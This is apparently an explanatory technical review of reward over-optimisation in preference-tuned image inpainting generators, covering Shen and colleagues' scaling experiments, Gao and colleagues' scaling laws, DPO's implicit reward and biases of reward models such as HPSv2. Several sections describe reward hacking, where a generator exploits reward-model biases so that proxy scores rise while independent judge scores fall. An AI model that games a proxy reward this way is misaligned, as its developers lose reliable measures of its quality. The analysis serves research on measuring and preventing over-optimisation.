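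The curves for BrushBench and EditBench had similar shapes. The curves for BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill did too, with one exception. Agreement between the benchmarks shows that a trend does not depend on one set of test pictures, but agreement between the generators is stronger evidence because they were trained separately.

The ensemble's pairs gave the best results under both kinds of scaling. PickScore's pairs also scaled well, but their results stayed below the ensemble's. With HPSv2's pairs, the scores from all four reward models improved with more candidates and more training data, but GPT-4's score worsened in the later stages.

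PickScore's pairs were the exception, because the ImageReward and HPSv2 scores moved in opposite directions on the two generators as scaling continued. A similar split was already present in the 16-candidate comparison, where PickScore's pairs lowered BrushNet's HPSv2 score and raised FLUX.1 Fill's on both benchmarks. Shen and colleagues again attribute the difference to how each scorer's preferences interact with each generator's usual style.

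A developer who trained on HPSv2's pairs and looked only at the reward models' scores would have seen progress and kept scaling, but the late decline in GPT-4's scores would have been a reason to stop earlier. Shen and colleagues call this decline significant and attribute it to reward hacking, made possible by biases that several of the reward models share.

A steady bias could produce this pattern. The bias enters the pairs more consistently as N grows, and longer training gives it more time to change the generator.

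The candidate-scaling result also resembles Tong and colleagues' Janus-Pro experiment, in which DPO on pairs chosen with HPS did best with eight candidates and worse with 16. They measured quality with benchmark metrics instead of GPT-4's ratings, so the two declines do not depend on the same evaluator. But both experiments used scorers from the HPS family, and neither shows that pairs from other reward models eventually cause a decline.

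### What each evaluator can show

Scores from the reward model that chose the pairs can show whether the optimisation worked. Training on pairs chosen by HPSv2 raised BrushNet's HPSv2 score on BrushBench from 27.51 to 27.82, so the generator learned something that HPSv2 rewards. The score GPT-4 gave it rose by only half a point. The training reward model's score can rise whether the pictures improve, stay the same or get worse.

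Other reward models can reveal errors peculiar to the training scorer only if they don't make the same errors. Of the four used to evaluate the scaling runs, HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic all build on CLIP. Aesthetic also ignores the prompt, so it doesn't penalise an attractive image that puts objects in the wrong places. ImageReward does not use CLIP, but *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that its training images come from DiffusionDB, a collection of user prompts and generated images. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) lists DiffusionDB among the sources of HPSv2's prompts too. A rise in all four scores on HPSv2's pairs is therefore much weaker evidence than the same rise from four unrelated evaluators.

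Reward-model scores and judge scores can also change by very different amounts. Shen and colleagues tested their two final models, trained on the ensemble's pairs, on a third dataset, *I Dream My Painting*. The final FLUX.1 Fill gained 3.6 points on HPSv2 there, compared with 1.3 on BrushBench, and 4.5 on HPSv3, compared with 0.9. Its GPT-4 score rose less on the third dataset than on BrushBench, by 2.9 points compared with 3.7.

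GPT-4 did not choose the training pairs, so the generator had no direct chance to exploit its weaknesses. It could still share the reward models' tastes. Its separate marks show what it rewarded in the final models on BrushBench:

| Gain over the untrained generator | Aesthetics | Structure | Match to prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

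Nearly nine tenths of BrushNet's gain came from the aesthetics score. That may be a real improvement, but aesthetics is also the score most susceptible to a general preference for bright or elaborate pictures.

Shen and colleagues repeated the evaluation with different weights, and the final models stayed ahead. They cut aesthetics from 40 points to 30 and raised structure from 30 to 40. If GPT-4 had marked each quality as before, BrushNet's gain would have shrunk to about 2.9 points, but it grew to 4.1. The marks therefore depend on the instructions, so the total is not a sum of three stable measurements.

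A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, also scored the final models higher on both benchmarks. It gave the final BrushNet 2.3 points more than the untrained version on BrushBench and 3.6 more on EditBench. The two judges disagreed on some other comparisons. GPT-4 scored HD-Painter, a rival inpainting method, above the untrained FLUX.1 Fill on both benchmarks, while Qwen3-VL scored it below. Qwen3-VL did not evaluate the scaling runs, so the evidence for the decline with HPSv2's pairs comes from GPT-4 alone.

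A judge also stops being independent if developers use its scores to design the training. One variant of the ensemble weights each reward model by its GPT-4 score in the 16-candidate comparison. GPT-4 then scored the resulting models higher, but this is weaker evidence than a gain from a judge that wasn't used to set the weights.

Object removal, in which the model replaces an object with the background behind it, allows a more objective test because a picture of the scene without the object can serve as the answer. Shen and colleagues trained both generators for this task, again with 16 candidates, and tested them on 600 images. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance from a reference picture, fell from 0.082 to 0.071 for BrushNet and from 0.051 to 0.047 for FLUX.1 Fill. Adding vivid colours would improve this score only if the real background were vivid. The result supports preference training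 but provides no evidence about scaling, because N stayed at 16.

### Agreement with people

The original study calls it an "untested assumption" that GPT-4 is an ideal evaluator. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked volunteers to compare 500 pairs of inpainting results. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the volunteers.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% |
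| HPSv2 | 82% |
| PickScore | 80% |
| Aesthetic | 80% |
| ImageReward | 77% |

With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of three to four percentage points. The order of HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic is therefore uncertain, and GPT-4's lead over HPSv2 is modest.

Average agreement with people is also a poor guide to how reliable an evaluator is late in scaling. HPSv2 agreed with people on 82% of the comparisons, yet Shen and colleagues conclude that training on its pairs led to reward hacking. Both can be true if the 500 pairs used to measure agreement included few of the exaggerated pictures that the generator learned to make. Likewise, GPT-4's 86% agreement supports using it on ordinary comparisons, but doesn't show that it is right when it disagrees with HPSv2 about a heavily trained model.

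In a separate user study, 30 volunteers compared whole systems without seeing the models' names. Each comparison used 100 randomly chosen pairs. The volunteers preferred the final FLUX.1 Fill in 62% of cases and HD-Painter in 15%, with ties in the rest. When the alternative was PowerPaint, another inpainting model, they preferred FLUX.1 Fill in 47% of cases and PowerPaint in 18%.

GPT-4 had scored HD-Painter six to seven points above PowerPaint on both benchmarks, but HD-Painter did worse than PowerPaint against the final FLUX.1 Fill. With only 100 pairs per comparison, part of that difference could be chance. The result still suggests that a gap of several points on GPT-4's scale may not match human preference.

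The volunteers also preferred the final FLUX.1 Fill to PrefPaint by 70% to 10%. PrefPaint is an inpainting model tuned by reinforcement learning, and *PrefPaint* reports that its reward model was trained on nearly 51,000 human-annotated images. The two systems started from different generators, so the result doesn't show that pairs labelled by public reward models are better than PrefPaint's approach.

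In the closest results, the final FLUX.1 Fill won 45% of comparisons and tied 40%, and the final BrushNet won 40% and tied 43%, apparently against their own untrained versions. Leaving out ties, people chose the tuned model in 75% and 70% of cases, respectively. These are good results for the ensemble's pairs, but the user study did not test the HPSv2 decline, because it did not compare early and late versions of a generator trained on HPSv2's pairs.

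### Confounds in the scaling curves

The sample-scaling curves show the amount of data in training steps. Shen and colleagues chose this unit because the two generators used different batch sizes. The same number of steps therefore represents a different amount of data for each generator. For example, 1,000 steps process 16,000 pairs at a batch size of 16 and 128,000 pairs at a batch size of 128.

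A larger problem is that the number of updates grows with the number of pairs. If GPT-4's score falls late in sample scaling, the cause may be the additional pairs, the additional updates or both. The curves show the combined effect of more data and longer training, so they cannot isolate the effect of a larger dataset.

The candidate-scaling curves don't have this problem, because the amount of training stays fixed while N changes. They are the better evidence that pair selection contributes to the decline with HPSv2.

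Differences in training settings affect both sets of curves. Shen and colleagues' search led to very different values for the three selection methods:

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet: learning rate | BrushNet: β | FLUX.1 Fill: learning rate | FLUX.1 Fill: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| PickScore | 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 |
| Ensemble | 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 |

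For BrushNet, the learning rate used with HPSv2 was 100 times the rate used with PickScore and ten times the rate used with the ensemble. Larger updates can move a generator much further from its starting point in the same number of steps. Some of the decline with HPSv2 could therefore come from the larger updates, which would exaggerate any bias in the pairs.

On FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2's learning rate was a tenth of the ensemble's, and its β was four times as large. A high learning rate therefore can't explain a decline there, but HPSv2's gentler settings may explain part of the ensemble's advantage. This comparison doesn't separate the ensemble's benefit from the effect of the settings, though the ensemble may well be the better way to choose pairs.

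Ma and colleagues used identical settings for every scorer in a reinforcement-learning experiment with ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and report less reward hacking with HPSv3. Identical settings remove one source of difference, but training can still move the generator further from the original with some scorers than with others, because their signals differ in strength and consistency. A fairer test would compare generators that had moved equally far from the original, as measured by an estimate of KL divergence.

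Training settings can matter more than the choice of reward model. In the 16-candidate comparison, which used the default learning rate, no reward model improved FLUX.1 Fill by more than 0.8 points on BrushBench, and the ensemble improved it by 0.7. The final version, also trained on the ensemble's pairs but with a higher learning rate, gained 3.7 points. A developer who tested only the default rate would have concluded that preference pairs hardly helped this generator.

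### Noise and an unexplained score

Repeated evaluations show how much the judge's average varies. Shen and colleagues give these means and standard deviations for GPT-4, without stating the number of repeats:

| Generator | BrushBench | EditBench |
|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, untrained | 79.4 ± 0.4 | 57.0 ± 1.2 |
| BrushNet, final | 83.1 ± 0.9 | 61.1 ± 0.8 |
| FLUX.1 Fill, untrained | 83.9 ± 0.4 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
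| FLUX.1 Fill, final | 87.6 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.6 |

The final models' gains and PickScore's 3.3-point gain for BrushNet on BrushBench are several times these spreads. HPSv2's half-point gains for BrushNet are within the noise, as are the differences between HPSv2, HPSv3 and the ensemble for FLUX.1 Fill on BrushBench, where all three scored between 84.6 and 84.7.

The spreads probably understate the uncertainty. If the repeats only re-evaluate the same trained generator, they don't measure the variation between training runs, and training again on the same pairs in a different random order could give a different score.

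One set of results is harder to explain. To show that their gains do not depend on carefully tuned settings, Shen and colleagues also report scores for both generators with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 4,000. They had already chosen these values for BrushNet with the ensemble, so BrushNet's scores should hardly change.

| Final model | BrushBench, main result | BrushBench, fixed settings | EditBench, main result | EditBench, fixed settings |
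|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 83.1 | 83.1 | 61.2 | 72.4 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 87.6 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 77.9 |

On BrushBench they don't. On EditBench, BrushNet's fixed-setting score is 11.3 points higher, about 15 times the reported spread. Shen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Since the listed settings are identical, it more likely comes from the evaluation than from the training. The two scores might come from different versions of GPT-4 or different test images, or one of them may be a mistake.

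Other EditBench figures are inconsistent too. Two rival methods have their GPT-4 scores swapped between tables. The final BrushNet scores 10.5 on ImageReward, against 7.7 for the final FLUX.1 Fill, although FLUX.1 Fill scores higher on every other evaluator. *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) gives ImageReward's usual range as −2 to +2, so these values are probably also multiplied by ten, and 10.5 may be a misprint. BrushBench is safer for drawing conclusions about small differences.

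### What a sound scaling measurement needs

To separate data from optimisation, a researcher could train on 10,000 and 40,000 distinct pairs, each for 2,000 and 8,000 steps at the same batch size. If the larger set gives better results after 8,000 steps, the extra pairs helped. If quality falls between 2,000 and 8,000 steps with both sets, longer training is the likelier cause. The other effects need their own comparisons:

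| Effect to measure | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More candidates | N, by using the first 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 images from one saved pool | Prompts, number of pairs and steps |
| More pairs | Number of distinct pairs | N, batch size and steps |
| Longer training | Steps | The set of pairs |
| Different scorer | Reward model | The candidates, and how far the generator moves |

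Drawing the candidates for every N from one saved pool prevents a lucky set of prompts or seeds from looking like an effect of N. A learning rate and β that work at N = 4 may change the model too much at N = 32, where the pairs favour the same features more consistently. The researcher can retune both for each N on separate prompts, or plot quality against the estimated KL divergence.

Random pairs are most useful as a control when models are trained on them under the same settings as on the chosen pairs. Shen and colleagues report random-pair results at the default learning rate of 10⁻⁷, while HPSv2's scaling runs on BrushNet used 10⁻⁵. If random pairs at the higher rate also lowered GPT-4's score, the training itself would be doing damage, but if only HPSv2's pairs lowered it, the labels would be the more likely cause.

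The researcher should also train several times at the most important points, especially around the apparent peak. They should keep the judge's version, instructions and test images the same throughout, because a change in the judge could otherwise look like an effect of the data, as may have happened with the EditBench scores.

Human comparisons are the best way to confirm a decline, but detecting a small difference takes many of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 comparisons, excluding ties. For a 55–45 preference, it needs about 780. For HPSv2, the most informative comparison would be between the generator at its highest GPT-4 score and the same generator at the end of scaling. A preference for the earlier version would confirm reward over-optimisation, while a preference for the later one would mean that the error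 was in GPT-4's scores.

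## Why gains level off or reverse as optimisation continues

True reward can level off or fall as optimisation continues. Levelling off means the gains have saturated, so more candidates or training steps use compute without making the generator better or worse. A fall in true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising is reward over-optimisation, and it leaves the developer with a worse generator than they had some steps earlier. Shen and colleagues interpret the late drop in GPT-4's ratings when HPSv2's pairs were used as over-optimisation.

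If the proxy reward falls along with the true reward, the problem is something other than over-optimisation, such as training that damages the generator's ability to denoise.

True reward can decline with more candidates, more training steps or a higher learning rate. Because these have no common unit, researchers studying language models usually plot true reward against the KL divergence from the original model.

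### How far selection moves the output

Rank all the images that a generator could produce for a prompt by score, and let u be an image's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-N selection makes an image at position u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1), the same weight that determines V(N). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners:

KL = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

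The last step holds because log u averages −1/N among the winners. For N = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. By symmetry, the worst of 16 is just as far from the original distribution, at the other end of the ranking.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact for language models, is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N candidates.

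Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to continuous outputs such as images. He proved that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two share a score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. The second condition is stricter than necessary, since the calculation above needs only that ties have zero probability.

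For image generators, the formula for KL divergence should be nearly exact when the reward model gives finely graded scores, but it can greatly overestimate the divergence when the scores are coarse. For example, if a quarter of the images share the top score, selection can make them at most four times as likely, so the KL divergence stays below log 4, or 1.39, at any N.

KL divergence measures changes in probability, which may not be visible in the images. Choosing the top scorer from 16 candidates gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats even if all 16 look almost the same.

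The square root of KL is often more convenient than KL itself. Shifting a bell curve of scores up by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2, so the gain in score is √(2·KL). Mroueh proves that no optimisation method can exceed this gain if the original scores have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. At 1.84 nats, the KL divergence for best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the best of 16 normal draws averages 1.77. Best-of-N is therefore close to the most efficient way to raise the score for a given KL divergence. But this limit applies to the proxy reward, and the true reward can behave quite differently.

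### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the relationship systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers from a language model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

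Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, and a is unrelated to a_N. For best-of-N, a is the initial rate of improvement and b controls how quickly that rate declines. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gains lasted longer.

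Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

To find the peak for best-of-N, set the slope of the gain to zero:

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

Suppose b = a/4. The gain then peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving log N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives N of about 147. The gain at that point is 2(a − a/2) = a, half of what it would have been had the initial rate of improvement continued. The table shows the same curve over a wider range.

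| N | KL | d | Gain in true reward, in units of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is so flat that the gain stays within about 10% of its maximum between N = 16 and N = 1,000. A researcher who tested only that range with a noisy judge would probably report saturation, because the decline becomes obvious only at much larger N. Apparent saturation may therefore be the top of an over-optimisation curve, and a researcher would have to test larger N to distinguish it from a true plateau.

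For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with different constants from those for best-of-N. Both the gains and the losses occurred at much higher KL divergence than with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods, because a model can change a great deal without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, targeted change can affect both. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

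Several of their other results matter for preference data:

- Training the proxy on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training it four times on the same comparisons did not raise it at all. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this test, a stronger model did not over-optimise sooner.
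- A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not produce a better model at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

They also derived the expected effect of collecting fresh human labels and training a new reward model several times during reinforcement learning. If a and b stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, the final gain rises by b·d·log k. This result doesn't apply to extra DPO rounds with the same image reward model, such as those Tong and colleagues ran on Janus-Pro, because the images are new but the reward model's errors are unchanged.

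### The same pattern in DPO

DPO uses no separate reward model during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation still occurs in language models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

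With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under weak constraints, most of the largest models peaked after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. They hadn't yet trained on any pair twice, so repeated data can't explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

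Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues to these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall more strongly than they support either formula.

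Among models of the same size trained with the same loss, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who stops training when the DPO loss levels off may therefore stop well after the win rate has peaked.

DPO can still over-optimise because the tuned model acts as its own reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. Training fits this reward to the labelled pairs, which cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere. When the reward for an unseen answer changes, so does how often the model produces that answer.

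Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A model can achieve this by giving each a probability of one half, but also by almost always producing C, which no one has judged. They also trained a small network on a single preference in an artificial task. Training with each of the three losses moved probability to sequences absent from the data.

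The DPO loss for image generators, which compares two denoising errors, has the same weakness. It can fall while the generator becomes less likely to produce either image. But a lower probability for the preferred example isn't always harmful. In the summarisation experiments, the win rate at first improved as the preferred summaries became less likely, and declined only later.

Keeping a model close to the reference does not remove every bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models with a tighter KL limit. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to move away from the reference. If the same is true of images, a β that keeps the generator close to the reference may limit the damage from a bias towards brightness, but also make brightness a larger share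 of what the generator learns.

### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons produced a better proxy, but they found no clean formula for the improvement. The √log M law of Aouad and colleagues, published in September 2026, supplies one. In full, it also includes the KL divergence: the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

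where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the furthest the tuned model may move from the original. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain. With few comparisons, a larger KL budget doesn't help, and with a small KL budget, more comparisons don't help.

In their model of independent normal draws, the true rewards have standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the possible answers suitable. The exact upper bound is

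gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

and its proof has two independent parts.

The KL part compares the tuned model with the original, which chooses without any information about reward. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. Applied to t times the reward, for any positive t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). This is the same square root that limits the proxy score.

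For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so each has only average expected reward. The tuned model therefore can't do better, on average, than choosing the best suitable answer among those compared. A prompt has at most 2pM such answers on average, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ·√(2·log m). Replacing m with 1 + 2pM accounts for the random number of suitable answers and gives the second bound. This bound holds however the developer trains the reward model or uses the comparisons.

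Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound. It compares each of about √(2M) answers with every other, which reveals their full order. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate, but the pattern takes more comparisons to appear.

According to the theorem, if the reward model made the best possible use of the data, the true reward would level off once the KL budget exceeded log M, but it would not fall. In practice it falls because reward models are imperfect, and tuning exploits their mistakes as the model moves further from its starting point.

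The experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and N went up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain from best-of-N, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M predicted the peak gain significantly better than log M.

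The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, which gives every answer a weight that grows exponentially with its score instead of keeping only the top one. They also added noise that reversed a third of the labels, which made the fits slightly looser. With this noise, log M fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy.

The curve doesn't separate the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained on every comparison once in batches of 600. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and gave the reward model one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and gave it 500. Longer training is a less likely explanation, because repeated passes over the same data didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

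The budget K should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so if K increases one-for-one with log M, N should grow in proportion to M.

The advice gives a rate of growth but no value for K. At M = 300,000, log M is 12.6, whereas the largest N in the experiment corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0. The right budget also depends on p, which a developer can't observe directly. A developer still has to find a good N for one dataset by experiment before using the law to adjust it for a larger one.

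### Two sources of pressure on an image generator

For image pairs, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, not the number of pairs used to train the generator. Labelling a million new pairs with HPSv2 adds no new information about what people like. Candidate scaling and sample scaling both leave M unchanged, but they can make the generator optimise more strongly for the reward model's score.

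Replacing the reward model changes M, but the law implies only a small benefit. HPSv2's training set has nearly six times as many comparisons as ImageReward's, but the square root of log M is only 7% higher. This is an illustration rather than a prediction, because the two models also differ in architecture, annotators and images, any of which could matter more.

Preference training on selected pairs has two sources of optimisation pressure. The number of candidates, N, determines how extreme the pairs are, and β, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the generator moves in response. At N = 16, the preferred images are 1.84 nats from the generator's original output, but training can move the generator further than that.

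A simpler method than DPO is to train only on the preferred images. A generator that learned to reproduce their distribution exactly would end up 1.84 nats from where it started. DPO instead rewards a growing difference between the preferred and dispreferred images, so the generator can go well beyond the best of its original candidates.

The consistency of machine labels adds to the problem. Suppose that 70% of people prefer image A to image B. Across many human labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the sigmoid's output is 0.7, and widening the gap between the two images beyond that point raises the loss. Even at N = 2, a reward model with fixed scores always scores the same image higher, so the target is 1, which the sigmoid's output can approach but never reach.

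A pair's weight in the update falls as the model fits it. With β = 2000, the weight starts at 0.5, then drops to 0.12 when the difference between the two changes in denoising error reaches −0.001, and to 0.018 at −0.002. It never reaches zero, and new pairs that favour the same feature keep moving the model towards it. IPO's loss, by contrast, sets a finite target for the difference, which may be why Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to over-optimisation.

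Over-optimisation can therefore occur even with a modest N if training runs long enough or uses large enough updates, while a large N may do no harm if the developer stops early. For a given length of training, raising N increases the risk because the pairs then reflect the reward model's biases more consistently.

The drop in Janus-Pro's scores between 8 and 16 images per prompt fits this account. Going from 8 to 16 shifts the distributions of chosen and rejected images by only another 0.63 nats each, which is small compared with the changes over which scores went from rising to falling in the best-of-N experiments on language models. If the drop wasn't due to chance, it more likely came from how the generator responded to the pairs than from selection alone.

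### Why β is an unreliable brake

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that a larger β does not always keep the model closer to the reference, because β also multiplies the size of each update. If Δ is the change in the log-probability gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers, the loss pushes Δ up with a strength of

β·σ(−β·Δ)

which is β/2 at the start of training. With a very small β the updates are tiny, so the model barely moves, although in theory it has more freedom. With a large β, the updates start out strong but fade after a small change. The model moves furthest at a value in between.

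Kruzhilov confirmed this on a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Of the four β values in the main comparison, 0.002 gave the largest final KL divergence, 0.83 nats per token. Raising β to 0.01 gave 0.54, and at the smallest value, 0.0005, the model stayed close to the reference. Some runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in KL divergence, so the loss isn't a reliable measure of how far a model has moved either.

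Kruzhilov tested only language models, but the DPO loss for image generators has the same form, so the effect should carry over. That would make the training settings used by Shen and colleagues even less alike than they look. For BrushNet, the learning rate was 100 times as large with HPSv2's pairs as with PickScore's, and β was twice as large. Under plain gradient descent, the first update from an otherwise identical pair would therefore be 200 times as large with HPSv2's settings. Adaptive optimisers rescale the updates, which would bring the ratio closer to 100.

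### What image experiments show about longer training

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tested the effect of training length alone. They used ordinary DPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, none of them chosen by a reward model. PickScore and HPSv2 both rose early in training, then levelled off or fell. Sample images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

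Rising denoising errors may explain the decline. The error rose on both images in a pair, including the preferred one, even as the gap between the two errors kept widening in the intended direction. Fu and colleagues then reduced the influence of the dispreferred image whenever it would have raised the error on the preferred one. With this change, both scores improved for longer and settled at a higher level. Since the data were the same, the decline must have come at least partly from how DPO uses the pairs.

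The automatic scores fell along with the visible quality of the samples, so this isn't reward over-optimisation in the strict sense. PickScore, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic's choices, is the nearest thing to a proxy reward in this experiment. Training seems to have damaged the generator itself, and a developer who tracked either score would have noticed.

Other image results are less consistent. *SEE-DPO* (2024) reports that reward rose sharply and then fell rapidly with D3PO, another DPO-style method for diffusion models. It found no early decline with ordinary DPO on the first release of Pick-a-Pic, and suggests that the larger dataset prevented it. Fu and colleagues used the even larger second release and still saw a decline, so a large dataset may only delay the decline. Differences in learning rate and training length could also explain the disagreement.

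Over-optimisation is clearer in methods that use the reward model throughout training. *VARD* (2025) examines reward backpropagation, which adjusts the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score, without selecting among candidates. Without a KL penalty, the training reward rose, but HPSv2, used as an independent check, often fell well below its starting value. In one example, the images degenerated into texture-like noise that no longer matched the prompt.

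No published study appears to have fitted a law like Gao and colleagues' or Aouad and colleagues' to preference pairs for image generators. A suitable law would need at least two inputs, N and the distance the generator moves in training, because training on identical pairs can move generators very different distances. That distance is hard to estimate for diffusion models because their exact image probabilities take so much computation. The peak at N = 147 in the worked example therefore doesn't mean that 16 candidates are safe for training an image generator.

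## What image reward models favour and miss

How soon a reward model's errors outweigh its benefits depends on which errors it makes. The model can give higher scores for a feature such as brightness, whether or not people want more of it. The preferred images are then brighter than the rejected ones, and the difference widens as N grows. The score can also hardly change when an image has a fault such as a sixth finger. The fault is then about as common among the preferred images as among the candidates, so the pairs do little to train the generator to avoid it.

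### Bright pictures and muted ones

In the inpainting experiments of Shen and colleagues, generators tuned on HPSv2's pairs made brighter, more detailed and more vividly coloured pictures than those tuned on PickScore's pairs. To measure the difference, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how bright the lighting, how complex the composition and how vivid the colours were in results on BrushBench.

| Generator | Pairs chosen by | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
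|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

For BrushNet, the gap between HPSv2 and PickScore ranges from 5.7 points for brightness to 10.6 for colour. For FLUX.1 Fill, it is never more than 1.2. With Qwen3-VL as a second judge, the bias had the same direction and the three methods ranked in the same order on every attribute. However, the colour gap for BrushNet was only 3.0 points, and the gaps for FLUX.1 Fill were all below 0.4.

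The comparison has no ratings for the untrained generators, so it can't show whether PickScore's pairs made BrushNet duller, HPSv2's pairs made it more vivid, or both. But PickScore's pairs lowered BrushNet's HPSv2 score much more than random pairs did, which suggests they moved it away from what HPSv2 rewards. BrushNet's much higher learning rate with HPSv2's pairs may also have widened the gap, if the rated models used the settings from the hyperparameter search.

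### Why the two scorers differ

Shen and colleagues looked for the cause in the data used to train each scorer. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset and had GPT-4 rate the preferred and rejected images on the same three attributes. The table shows how much higher the preferred images scored.

| Training data | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2, used for HPSv2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
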